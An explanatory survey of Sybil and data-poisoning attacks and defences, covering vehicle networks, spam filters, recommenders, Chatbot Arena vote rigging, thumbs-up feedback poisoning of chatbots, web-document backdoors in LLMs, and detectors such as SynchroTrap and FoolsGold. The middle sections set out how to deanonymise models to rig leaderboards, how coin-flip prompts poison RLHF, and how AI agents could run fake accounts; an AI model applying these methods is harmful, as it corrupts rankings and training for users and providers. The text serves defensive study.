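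Neither attack poisons training data. In both studies, the controller had finished training before the false messages arrived, so its parameters didn't change and it would work normally again once the fake vehicles disappeared. Poisoning would occur if a city recorded the messages and later retrained the controller on them. The controller might then learn to expect heavy traffic in a lane that is usually empty, and keep giving it long green phases after the attack had ended. This concern is reasonable, but the size of the effect can't be estimated from these experiments.

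A trajectory predictor estimates where a nearby vehicle is going from its recent movement. Invented vehicles could affect it both in use and in training. If an invented car reports a steady 20 metres per second, the predictor will predict that it will be 60 metres further on in three seconds, and an automated car that relies on this may brake for an empty space. A predictor trained on such tracks may also make worse predictions about real cars. Xu and colleagues describe prediction errors as an aim of the replay attack, but they measured only how well they could detect the attack.

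### Is the movement possible?

Plausibility checks compare a vehicle's messages with one another and with basic physics. One check predicts the next position from the last one, assuming constant speed, and measures the error:

$$e_t = \lVert p_t - (p_{t-1} + v_{t-1}\,\Delta t) \rVert$$

Here $p_t$ is the reported position, $v_t$ the reported velocity and $\Delta t$ the time between messages. Suppose a car reports that it is 100 metres along a road at 20 metres per second. One second later it reports 112 metres and the same speed. The expected position was 120 metres, so the error is 8 metres. The change in position also implies a speed of 12 metres per second rather than the reported 20.

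Hard braking can't explain the mismatch between the car's reported positions and speed. If the car braked from 20 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared, the strongest braking in the VeReMi simulation, it would still cover 17.5 metres in one second, and its reported speed would fall to 15 metres per second. GPS error could account for some of the mismatch, so a real system needs to tolerate a few metres. But an attacker can avoid the mismatch by calculating a consistent track. An invented car passes the check if it reports a steady 20 metres per second and positions of 100, 120 and 140 metres at one-second intervals.

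Another check counts how many identities report the same position at the same moment. Two cars can't occupy one spot, so any overlap suggests a Sybil or a faulty sensor. This helps when an attacker copies a real car's position, but not when the attacker places invented cars in gaps.

Xu and colleagues list results for a detector that applies fixed thresholds to checks like these. Its F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are correct, was 98.9% on random flooding, 74.2% on false congestion, 69.1% on disruptive flooding and 52.4% on replayed traffic. The detector is much better at catching impossible movement than movement copied from real traffic.

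### Radio evidence

An attacker can invent a position, but its signal still comes from a real transmitter. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Sybil Attack Detection Scheme Based on Edge Computing*, use signal strength to detect Sybils among mobile devices. In their model, a receiver at distance $d$ measures

$$R = \frac{P k}{d^{\alpha}},$$

where $P$ is the transmission power, $k$ is a constant and $\alpha$ describes how quickly the signal weakens. An attacker can change $P$ to seem nearer or further away, but the ratio between two receivers cancels it out:

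$$\frac{R_2}{R_1} = \left(\frac{d_1}{d_2}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If the attacker is 50 metres from the first receiver and 100 metres from the second, in open space where $\alpha = 2$, the ratio is 1/4 for every Sybil, however strongly the attacker transmits. The ratio should be 1 for an invented car whose reported position is halfway between the receivers.

Because devices can move, Yuan and colleagues measure the ratio twice. They calculate how far a device could have moved between measurements and which second ratios are possible. An identity is suspicious if its second ratio falls outside that range, or if it is new and its ratio fits a device that previously used another name. On the road, the second rule would make honest cars look suspicious whenever they changed pseudonyms.

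The environment also affects signal strength. Yuan and colleagues give values of $\alpha$ between 2.7 and 3.5 for urban areas. If $\alpha$ is 3, the ratio in the example is 1/8 instead of 1/4, so a receiver that assumes open space would misjudge an honest car's position. Cars travelling side by side have nearly the same ratio, so they may look like one transmitter.

Direction of arrival provides separate evidence. A receiver with several antennas can work out a signal's direction by comparing when the wave reaches each of them. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (Gil, Yemini and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers have already used this to find Sybils among robots. Ten cars that supposedly surround a junction should not all transmit from the same direction, although several honest cars in a queue might. Both methods become weaker if the attacker has more than one transmitter. An attacker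 with two cars, for example, can divide the Sybils between two real locations.

### From single tracks to groups of vehicles

A sequence model processes a series of messages from one identity and learns how normal movement and communication change over time. It can detect when a replayed track turns erratic, but an attacker who changes pseudonym after a few messages gives it little data to analyze. Because it processes each identity separately, it may also fail to detect that five cars always keep exactly the same distance from one another.

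A graph neural network can use the relationships between identities. It links identities that are near each other or in radio contact, repeatedly combines each identity's features with those of its neighbours, and then classifies each identity. Sybil-TraceGuard combines a graph network with sequence models to find the attacking car as well as its Sybils.

The system works in two stages. The first groups incoming messages by their movement, gives messages less weight as they age, and uses some labelled examples to decide which groups look like attacks. To save computation, only suspicious identities go on to the second stage, where the graph network examines how identities relate to one another and two sequence models look for short-term and longer-term inconsistencies. The system then labels each identity as a normal vehicle, a source attacker or a Sybil.

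Xu and colleagues trained and tested the system on ten minutes of simulated morning traffic on one road, the Route d'Esch. The datasets contain 175,721 to 347,245 records per attack. The team created the labels from the simulator, which tracks which physical car sent each message. They hid 80% of the labels in the main tests because real labels would be hard to obtain. To learn from the unlabelled data, the system trains one copy of the model on slightly altered inputs to match the predictions of a second, slowly changing copy.

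The comparison methods included decision-tree methods, sequence models and a simpler graph network. The table shows Sybil-TraceGuard's F1 score averaged over the three classes, the best comparison method's score, the share of source attackers that Sybil-TraceGuard identified, and the share of normal vehicles that it wrongly labeled malicious.

| Attack | Sybil-TraceGuard F1 | Best rival F1 | Attackers identified | Normal vehicles accused |
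|---|---|---|---|---|
| False congestion | 94.91% | 93.70% | 96.88% | 0.16% |
| Random flooding | 97.03% | 96.70% | 95.45% | 0.07% |
| Disruptive flooding | 98.96% | 97.13% | 99.16% | 0.17% |
| Replayed traffic | 98.89% | 98.15% | 100.00% | 0.19% |

The lead in F1 is at most 1.8 points, but the difference in finding attackers is often larger. Under false congestion, the best competing method by F1 identified only 76% of source attackers. Another identified 97% but also accused 18.5% of normal vehicles. Results are closer under random flooding, where a decision-tree method found 82% of attackers without accusing any normal vehicles.

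Looking at behaviour over time contributed most to detection. Removing the part that does this lowered the F1 score for random flooding from 97% to 70%. The number of labels mattered much less. Under false congestion, the score was 95.3% with 60% of labels hidden and 94.1% with 95% hidden.

The first stage performs consistently across all four attacks, with reported F1 scores between 95.6% and 98.6%. Xu and colleagues say it sets new benchmarks on all four, but their own comparison lists higher scores from other methods on every attack except replayed traffic. Some of those methods did much worse elsewhere.

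The evidence for tracing is also limited. The scores measure how well the system tells attackers from Sybils, but not whether it matches each Sybil to the right attacker. The match is obvious when there is only one attacker, but with two, the system could label every identity correctly without determining which attacker controls each Sybil. Xu and colleagues show the matching in a single example of disruptive flooding, where the system used five seconds of messages to link seven short-lived Sybils to one source. Such a match would identify the device in the car but not the driver.

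### What simulated benchmarks leave open

A simulator records who sent each message, which is usually impossible to know on a real road. It also lets researchers repeat the same attack against different detectors. VeReMi's simulated data is therefore useful for comparing methods and finding which traces they miss, such as the replayed traffic that the threshold detector missed.

Good scores may still depend on features of the simulation. Cars in the Sybil-TraceGuard tests send one message a second, rather than up to ten, and change pseudonyms every three minutes. The team trained the system on the first 70% of the data and tested it on the last 15%, which would be about 90 seconds of traffic. Some cars, and even some pseudonyms, could therefore appear in both sets. One of the system's inputs is the number of pseudonyms belonging to each identifier. Certificates on real roads are supposed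 to hide this information, and it is unclear what would supply the identifier outside a simulator.

Xu and colleagues also tested the trained system on other roads and in afternoon traffic. The F1 score fell from 94.9% to 93.1% on the other roads and to 93.8% in the afternoon. The first drop is 1.8 points, although the paper gives it as 0.82. The system still wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of normal vehicles in both tests, while the simpler graph network flagged 24% and 19%. This is good evidence that the system did not just learn one street, but all the traffic came from the same simulator.

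Sybil-TraceGuard has not been tested on unseen attacks, which would be a harder test. The nearest evidence comes from VADGAN, an earlier detector that learns without labelled attacks. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, its F1 score ranged from 100% on false congestion to 76% on disruptive flooding. A detector that has never seen an attack can therefore do very well or quite poorly, depending on how closely the attack imitates normal traffic. The four simulated attackers also do not change their behaviour to avoid the detector.

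Attackers would probably also be much rarer on real roads. Suppose a city has 10,000 honest cars and one attacker, and the system judges each car once. At a false accusation rate of 0.16%, it would accuse 16 honest cars and probably the attacker, so about 94% of its accusations would be wrong. Repeated checks could add false accusations every day. An operator could require several independent alarms before revoking a car's certificates, but that would give the attacker more time.

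Xu and colleagues leave tests on real vehicle messages to future work. Recordings of ordinary traffic would be enough to measure how often the system flags honest drivers because of poor GPS, faulty sensors or a dense traffic jam. To measure how many attackers it detects, researchers would probably have to stage attacks on a closed road, where they know which car sent each message.

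## Fake accounts that report, rate and vote

Most online services accept reports, ratings and votes from anyone with an account, whereas a car needs a certificate before other cars will trust its messages. Services often use this feedback as training data. Mail providers train spam filters on users' reports, shops and film sites use ratings to decide what to recommend, and AI companies use votes and thumbs-up signals to rank and tune chatbots. A single report, rating or vote carries little information, so services collect millions of them. One dishonest account usually has little effect, which gives an adversary a reason to open many.

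### Spam reports

A simple spam filter scores a phrase by the share of messages containing it that users have labelled as spam. If users have labelled 900 such messages as spam and 100 as not spam, the filter treats the phrase as 90% likely to mean spam. If a spammer uses one account to report ten more of these messages as "not spam", the score falls to 89%. If the spammer uses 200 accounts and each reports ten, the score falls to 30%, and the filter now treats the phrase as evidence that a message is not spam.

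Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported that Google regularly saw advanced spam groups try this on Gmail, including at least four large campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't give the number of accounts or the effect on the filter, so this is good evidence that spammers try the method, but not that it works.

Bursztein advises providers to limit how many training examples each user can contribute, or to give less weight to users who report a lot. If the filter in the example counted only one report per account, 200 accounts would lower the score to 75%, and the spammer would need 2,000 accounts to reach 30%. But such limits also create demand for accounts, and Bursztein describes rate limiting as a major reason for the busy black market in accounts and internet addresses.

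An attacker may also want the filter to block honest mail. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make the SpamBayes filter useless. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, and once the filter has learned to associate those words with spam, it starts blocking ordinary mail. A more focused version of the attack stopped a victim from receiving particular messages. The attacker needs to get messages into the training data but doesn't need an account that reports them.

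### Ratings and recommendations

If a product has 1,000 ratings that average three stars, one false five-star rating raises the average by 0.002, and 500 raise it to 3.67. In 2017, according to Bursztein, a group from the anonymous forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in the Apple and Google app stores. If each person used one account, this was collusion rather than a Sybil attack.

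Personal recommendations can be easier to manipulate than overall averages. Many recommenders find users with similar tastes and predict that a person will like what those users liked. Suppose a film site predicts a viewer's rating by averaging the ratings of the 20 users whose past ratings are closest to the viewer's, and all 20 gave a certain film three stars. An adversary creates accounts that rate popular films the way this kind of viewer does and give the chosen film five stars. If one fake account replaces a real user in the group of 20, the prediction rises to 3.1. If ten do, it rises to 4.0.

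Even on a site with a million accounts, ten fake ones could supply most of the ratings for an item that few people have rated, just as a few fake cars can be most of the traffic on one road. The fake accounts need believable rating histories, which an attacker can copy from public averages. Profiles made this way resemble one another, but they also resemble the honest users they imitate. A site that removes tight groups of similar users may therefore remove the honest users whose tastes it predicts best.

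Bursztein warns against letting feedback trigger penalties directly, because attackers will use it against competitors. The owner of content that receives fake likes may also be innocent. Google often saw attackers add fake likes to legitimate content, either to hide which content was their own or to get the owner punished.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks chatbots by public vote. A user types a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer without showing their names, and the user picks the better answer. The site then reveals the names and adds the vote to its data. It gives each model a score $r$, chosen so that the scores fit all the votes as well as possible under the Bradley–Terry model:

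$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

A model that is 100 points ahead of another should win 64% of their contests. A high ranking is valuable advertising, so a company has a reason to cheat.

The site hides model names to prevent this, but the wording of an answer can reveal which model wrote it. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, sent the same prompts to 22 models many times and trained a simple classifier on the words in the answers. With well-chosen prompts, it recognised a target model more than 95% of the time. Asking "Who are you?" also identified the model over 90% of the time, but the site discards votes when an answer names the model.

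An attacker can then vote for the target whenever it appears and abstain otherwise. Huang and colleagues simulated this attack using about 1.7 million real votes and did not attack the live site.

| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

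The model in third place was hard to move because it already had 77,509 votes, more than any of the models ranked near it. The 3,127 votes used to move the fifth-place model to first are about 0.2% of all votes on the site, but 6% of the votes involving that model.

The attacker sends far more prompts than votes because the target rarely appears, so limits on each account matter. Without them, one account could carry out the whole attack, and the main cost would be training the classifier, at about $440. If each account could send only 100 prompts, the rise from fifth to first would take 2,060 accounts. Those accounts would cost between $62 and $1,030 at the 3 to 50 cents that Cao, Jia and Gong quote for a phone-verified Google account.

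Huang and colleagues also propose a test for suspicious voters. The site calculates how probable an account's votes would be if they came from an ordinary user, and flags the account if its votes are less probable than those of 99% of simulated honest accounts. This catches attackers who vote at random when the target is absent, but not those who follow the public ranking in these cases. The site could expose them by publishing a slightly altered ranking, because attackers who copy it will make the same errors. But this would give honest readers a less accurate ranking.

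Sybils weaken any test that examines one account at a time. If 2,060 accounts split 3,127 false votes evenly, each casts only one or two for the target model, as many honest users will also have done.

### Votes that don't involve the target

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the contests that the first attack leaves unused. Votes in these contests can still affect the target's rank because all the scores depend on one another. If the target is just behind model Y, a vote against Y helps the target. A vote for a model that the target has often beaten also helps, because those past wins then count for more.

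The team tested this on six small open models, using the same collection of votes. In the ideal case, where the attacker knew every model's name, 20,000 votes raised a target by about ten places. Voting only when the target appeared raised it by four places. The target rose by five or six places even when it never appeared in the attacker's contests. These figures count every contest as a vote, so they correspond to prompts in the table above.

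In a more realistic test with 25 models, hidden names and about 23,000 past votes, the two versions of the attack raised a model's rank by an average of five and three places, though such a small board is easier to manipulate than the full site. Huang and colleagues had suggested rejecting repeated prompts, so that attackers would need a new classifier for each one, at about $2.20 per prompt, or more than $450,000 for 206,000 prompts. This test weakens that defence, because Min and colleagues trained a single classifier on thousands of prompts, and it named the correct model out of 25 about 79% of the time on prompts it had not seen.

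Min and colleagues also tried filtering votes instead of accounts, since an attacker may have many accounts. Their filter discards a vote if the losing model had been very likely to win. The strictest setting discards such votes when the losing model's expected win rate was above 70%, but the attack still raised its target model by six or seven places. The filter also removes honest votes, because a model that wins 80% of its contests still loses 20% of them.

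Both teams warned Chatbot Arena in 2024. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users, and its operators began adding logins and CAPTCHAs. When Huang and colleagues did their study, the operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. This is somewhat reassuring, although an attack spread over many accounts would be hard to notice.

*InterPol* (2026) reduced the number of prompts these attacks need by training a better method of identifying models and by also voting against higher-ranked rivals. Raising OpenAI's o3 from fifth place to first took 22,200 prompts, compared with 45,800 when the attacker voted only for o3. Smaller rises took 50% to 90% fewer prompts. Voting against rivals matters more as a site adds models, because each model appears in a smaller share of randomly chosen pairs. With about 300 models on the live site, a given model appears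 in only one in 150 pairs.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) also examines tactics such as nominating models whose presence helps the target and choosing prompts in languages that favour it. Choosing prompts this way might not need any dishonest votes. According to the paper, manipulation is feasible on boards with about 100,000 votes, such as LMArena's boards for code and search. The main text board has more than 5 million votes and would need more false ones, but the paper reports that protection against manipulation does not grow exponentially with size. If the number of false votes needed grows in proportion to the total, the text board would take about fifty times as many as a board of 100,000, which an attacker could supply by using more accounts.

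Leaderboards for other kinds of models have the same weakness. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) finds that image generators can also be identified from their pictures.

### Teaching a chatbot with the thumbs-up button

Some providers periodically retrain chatbots on feedback from ordinary users, so a false thumbs-up can change the model itself, while a false leaderboard vote changes its reputation. The feedback seems hard to abuse because users can only rate answers that the chatbot has written.

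In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025, revised 2026), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues got around this by asking the chatbot to flip a coin. The chatbot was to say that a "wag" is an African jungle animal that likes apples if the coin landed on heads, and that no such species exists if it landed on tails. The attacker gave the false answer a thumbs-up and the true one a thumbs-down.

Randomness matters because feedback can strengthen an answer only if the model sometimes gives it, and has little left to strengthen if the model always does. The main training method in the study, called KTO, minimises

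$$1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,(r - z_0)\big), \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $f$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and $r$ measures how much more likely the new model is than the old one to give answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect, and $z_0$ is a baseline. A thumbs-up therefore raises $r$, which makes the answer more likely.

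The team trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them poisoned. When the model then chose between two statements about wags, it picked the false one 51% of the time, up from 5%. The rate was 65% if the attacker had added "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompts. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

The effect was much weaker in open-ended answers. When asked about wags or false financial news, the model usually reverted to its earlier knowledge, even when 40% of the feedback was poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The effect was also smaller with DPO, another common training method, at about 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open-ended answers. The paper calls this comparable to KTO, which overstates the similarity.

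Insecure code was a more worrying exception. The attacker rewarded programs that skipped a security check when connecting to a website. After training with 200 poisoned examples, the model left out the check in 60% of the programs it wrote. The model could already write the code both ways, so the feedback only had to make the insecure version more likely.

The number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share. In the test with false financial news, adding 100 poisoned examples to 10,000 clean ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. Hillel and colleagues suggest this happens because the poisoned examples all shift the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and doesn't counteract the shift.

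All the poisoned feedback in the experiment could have come from one user. If a provider accepted only one rating per account, the attacker would need 200 accounts to submit 200 examples, which would cost $6 to $100 at the prices above. A provider could more easily discard prompts that dictate the answer, such as the coin-flip instructions. Those prompts also worked on GPT-5, OpenAI's commercial model, which gave the false answer 43% of the time. But Hillel and colleagues trained only open models on the poisoned feedback, and they note that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't see. They contacted major providers about the weakness.

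*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) considers a more limited attacker, who can only reverse preferences in an existing dataset. According to the paper, a changed preference affects the trained model indirectly, and its effect is harder to predict than that of a changed numerical reward. Chatbot users have an advantage over this attacker because they choose the prompts and can aim their feedback at one subject.

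### Poisoned documents on the web

Language models also learn from public web pages, so an attacker can try to poison them by publishing pages instead of submitting feedback. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on up to 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, although the largest trained on far more clean text. If each document had 1,000 tokens, the 250 documents would make up about a millionth of the largest dataset.

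This is a problem for defenders who rely on the size of the dataset, but it doesn't mean that 250 documents can teach a model any false claim. A backdoor responds to a rare trigger, so almost nothing in the clean text contradicts it, whereas many accurate pages would contradict a false claim about a famous person.

One person can write 250 documents, so extra identities are more useful for getting the documents into the training data than for increasing the attacker's share of the text. A data collector may remove near-copies, limit how much text it takes from one site, or ignore sites with a poor reputation. An attacker with accounts on many forums, wikis and code repositories can place differently worded documents where the collector is likely to look. Other accounts can reply to the documents, link to them or vote for them. If the collector keeps only pages that three forum users have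 recommended, for example, the attacker needs three accounts.

Fake accounts can also make a claim look independently confirmed. A human editor, or a chatbot that searches the web, may be more likely to accept a claim found on ten pages by apparently unrelated authors than one found on ten pages of a single person's website. A defender has to find out whether the authors are really separate people, which counting the pages won't reveal.

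### Accounts that act together

Facebook faced a similar problem with likes, followers and photo uploads. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which searches for accounts that repeatedly act on the same targets at about the same times and does not analyze what they write.

SynchroTrap records each action as an account, a time and a "constraint object", such as the page that the account liked or the internet address it used. Two actions by different accounts match if they share the object and happen within a set time of each other, for example one hour. If $A_i$ is the set of actions by account $i$ over a week, the similarity of two accounts is

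$$\mathrm{Sim}(i,j) = \frac{|A_i \cap A_j|}{|A_i \cup A_j|},$$

the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions, with each matched pair counted once. This measure is called Jaccard similarity. It is 0 if nothing matches and 1 if everything does.

Take three accounts that each like four pages in a week:

| Page | Account A | Account B | Account C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 10:00 | Monday 10:20 | Monday 18:00 |
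| 2 | Tuesday 14:00 | Tuesday 14:40 | Tuesday 14:30 |
| 3 | Wednesday 9:00 | Wednesday 9:10 | |
| 4 | Thursday 20:00 | | |
| 5 | | Friday 12:00 | |
| 6 | | | Saturday 11:00 |
| 7 | | | Sunday 16:00 |

A and B match on pages 1, 2 and 3. Together they have eight actions, or five if each matched pair is counted once, so their similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. A and C both liked page 1, but eight hours apart, so they match only on page 2. Their similarity is 1/(4 + 4 − 1) = 0.14, the same as for B and C.

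With a threshold of 0.5, SynchroTrap would link A and B and leave C unlinked. It then groups all accounts connected by a chain of links, so a fourth account that resembled B but not A would still join their group. Facebook kept its real thresholds secret. It acted only on groups of more than 200 accounts, because almost every account in groups that large turned out to be malicious.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found more than 2 million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. Security staff checked random samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the sampled accounts were malicious. In every use where Facebook already had another detector, most of the accounts SynchroTrap found were new. Facebook challenged the accounts with CAPTCHAs, cancelled their coordinated actions and checked the photos they had posted. SynchroTrap caught between 5% and 15% of the accounts twice,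 partly because attackers or the accounts' real owners had passed the challenges.

Many of these accounts belonged to real users, so they were not Sybils in the narrow sense. In a sample of those promoting malicious apps, 29% were fake, while attackers had taken over at least 64% through malware or by tricking their owners. SybilRank, which relies on friendships, gave middling or high ranks to some of the accounts that SynchroTrap caught.

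The figures measure how often SynchroTrap was right about the accounts it flagged, not how many it missed. An attacker can avoid matches by spreading actions out. If B waited two hours longer before each like, its similarity to A would fall to zero. Cao and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many accounts can act on one target without being caught, even if the attacker has unlimited accounts. With $w$ time windows in the detection period, the limit is

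$$\binom{w}{\lfloor w/2 \rfloor}.$$

For a week of one-hour windows, $w$ is 168 and the limit is about $2 \times 10^{49}$, which is too high to offer practical protection. The true limit may be far lower, but the proof doesn't show this. The economics of selling likes probably gave better protection. Customers want a certain number of likes by a deadline, and internet addresses cost money, so the seller has to run many accounts from a few addresses in a short time.

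### Accounts with the same habits

Even if A and B never act at the same time, they may use the site in the same unusual way. *You are How You Click* (Wang, Konolige and colleagues, 2013) looked for this in clickstreams, the records of what each user clicks and when. *Clickstream User Behavior Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) is a longer version of that work.

The data came from 9,994 Sybils and 5,998 normal users on the Chinese social network Renren. Sybils spent 41% of their clicks sending friend requests, while normal users spent 76% of theirs looking at photos. About 70% of Sybil sessions lasted less than 100 seconds. Renren allowed each account 50 friend requests a day, so attackers logged in to one account, used up its allowance and quickly moved on to the next.

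To compare two accounts, the simplest version of the method lists every short sequence of clicks that appears in each record, then computes

$$D(S_1, S_2) = 1 - \frac{|T(S_1) \cap T(S_2)|}{|T(S_1) \cup T(S_2)|},$$

where $T(S)$ is the set of sequences in record $S$. This is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity, so a small distance means similar habits. Let R be a friend request, V a profile visit and P a photo view, and suppose that A clicks RRVR, B clicks RVRR and C clicks PPRP. Counting single clicks and pairs, A and B both have R, V, RR, RV and VR, so their distance is 0. C has P, R, PP, PR and RP. It shares only R with A, so one sequence out of nine is common to both, and their distance is 0.89.

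The version used in practice also includes the time between clicks and how often each sequence occurs. It puts accounts with similar records into about 100 groups. A group counts as normal if it contains at least one user staff have verified, and as suspicious otherwise. With 500 verified users, the method wrongly flagged 0.7% of normal users on Renren and missed a few per cent of the Sybils.

Renren's security team then ran the detector on a million users and found 22,000 suspects, including a new kind of spammer who hid advertising text inside images. LinkedIn ran it on 40,000 users. It marked about 1,700 of 4,000 already suspicious accounts as likely Sybils and found 200 new ones. Both companies were pleased, but neither published error rates, so these tests are weaker evidence than the original data.

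Wang and colleagues also considered Sybils that copy normal users perfectly. They looked at the most unusual users in each normal group, and 99% of them made no more than ten friend requests, posts or profile visits a day. A Sybil that stayed within these limits could send very little spam. But a false vote or spam report takes only one click, so the same limits do little to stop an adversary with thousands of accounts.

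### When every account has its own style

SynchroTrap and the clickstream detector were built when operators ran accounts with simple scripts. A language model can now write a different prompt, review or complaint for each account, and an AI agent can keep regular hours, look at photos for ten minutes and then vote. Removing duplicate text stops very little of this. Varied wording would not affect SynchroTrap, which ignores text, but the agents could vary their timing too. A company that wants to climb a leaderboard may have no deadline, so it could spread 3,127 false votes over two months, at about 52 a day.

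If a simple classifier can recognise a chatbot from its answers, a service might also notice that one model had written the posts of hundreds of accounts. Identifying the model would be harder than on Chatbot Arena, where the attacker chooses the prompt and knows which models are taking part. A match would not by itself show that the accounts were fake, since many honest people use the same few models to write.

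The accounts still have to push towards the same result, however differently they write and click. A service can look for groups that keep favouring one product or model, although real fans do this as well. It can also test the trained system without deciding which accounts are fake. Bursztein recommends comparing each new spam filter with the previous one on the same mail, and releasing the new one only if it correctly classifies a fixed set of verified messages.

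Such checks work best when an attack causes broad damage. In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, the poisoned chatbot did about as well as before on general knowledge, so a provider would have found the false information only by asking about wags.

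## Detecting Sybils in federated learning by the similarity of their updates

SynchroTrap compares accounts by what they like and when they log in. A federated learning server has much less information about its clients' behaviour, but it receives their model updates and can compare those. FoolsGold, a defence Fung and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses this comparison to give less weight to clients whose updates are too similar. They published an extended version of the work in 2020.

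Sybils that serve the same goal have to push the model in the same direction. If five Sybils are all used to make the model classify 1s as 7s, their updates will raise and lower the same parameters. Honest clients with different data have no such common direction, so a client with pictures of 3s and another with pictures of 8s change different parts of the model.

Krum treats similarity between updates as a sign of honesty, so extra Sybils make each Sybil look more trustworthy. FoolsGold flags clients whose updates are unusually similar, so each extra Sybil makes the whole group easier to detect. Unlike Krum, FoolsGold also doesn't require the server to guess the number of attackers.

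### The algorithm

FoolsGold runs on the server and needs no change to the clients' software. In round $T$, it first adds up everything that client $i$ has sent so far:

$$H_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_{i,t}$$

Clients train on a small random batch of their data each round, so two Sybils may send quite different updates in the same round. Over many rounds, these random differences tend to cancel, leaving the part of the updates that serves the Sybils' shared goal.

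The server then compares the directions of these totals using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The length of an update makes no difference, so a Sybil can't disguise itself by sending the same update at twice the size. Each parameter $k$ also has an importance $s_k$, which gives a weighted similarity:

$$cs_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k s_k H_{ik} H_{jk}}{\sqrt{\sum_k s_k H_{ik}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k s_k H_{jk}^2}}$$

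FoolsGold gives more weight to important parameters when it compares updates. Otherwise, Sybils could make themselves look different by changing parameters that hardly affect the model's output. FoolsGold measures importance by the size of the parameters in the model's last (output) layer, and can either weight parameters by size or ignore all but the largest. In deep networks it compares only the output layer, because the effect of earlier layers on the output is harder to work out.

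For each client, the server finds the highest similarity to any other client:

$$v_i = \max_{j \neq i} cs_{ij}$$

Because this is a maximum and not an average, one close match is enough to expose a Sybil among any number of honest clients.

An honest client may resemble the Sybils by accident, especially if it holds the class they are attacking. But the Sybils will usually resemble one another even more. FoolsGold therefore has a step called pardoning. Whenever $v_j$ is greater than $v_i$, it reduces the similarity that counts against client $i$:

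$$cs_{ij} \leftarrow cs_{ij} \cdot \frac{v_i}{v_j}$$

Each client's weight is 1 minus its highest remaining similarity. The server divides all the weights by the largest one:

$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} cs_{ij}, \qquad \alpha_i \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_i}{\max_j \alpha_j}$$

The most distinctive client now has a weight of 1. If all clients are honest and about equally similar to one another, they all keep nearly full weight.

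The last step uses the logit function to push weights towards 0 or 1:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$$

The server sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. The constant $\kappa$ controls how sharply the function separates clients. At $\kappa = 1$, a weight below about 0.38 becomes 0 and a weight above about 0.62 becomes 1. The server then multiplies each client's latest update by its weight and adds the results to the model.

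### An example with four clients

Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, and two honest clients have a similarity of 0.2 to everyone.

| | Each Sybil | Each honest client |
|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Weight before rescaling | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Weight after rescaling | 0.025 | 1 |
| Final weight | 0 | 1 |

Pardoning makes no difference here. It cuts an honest client's similarity to the Sybils from 0.2 to 0.04, but the two honest clients' similarity to each other stays at 0.2.

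Pardoning matters if an honest client has a similarity of 0.6 to the Sybils. Without it, the client's weight would be 0.4 before rescaling and 0.5 at the end, so the client would lose half its influence. Pardoning lowers the similarity to 0.37, and the client ends with full weight.

The logit matters when there are many Sybils, because their small weights add up. If 990 Sybils each had a weight of 0.025, their combined weight would be 24.75, compared with 10 for ten honest clients. Setting small weights to exactly 0 removes this advantage.

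### What the tests found

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on handwritten digits (10 honest clients), faces of ten people (10), records of network traffic (23), and product reviews (50). Each dataset had one honest client per class, and in the basic tests that client held all the examples of its class. The models ranged from a single layer to a face recognition network with 128 million parameters.

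In the most extreme test, 990 Sybils joined ten honest clients and tried to make the digit-recognition model misclassify one digit. FoolsGold stopped the attack and kept accuracy high. It also stopped most attacks by five Sybils, and by five groups of five Sybils that each had a different target.

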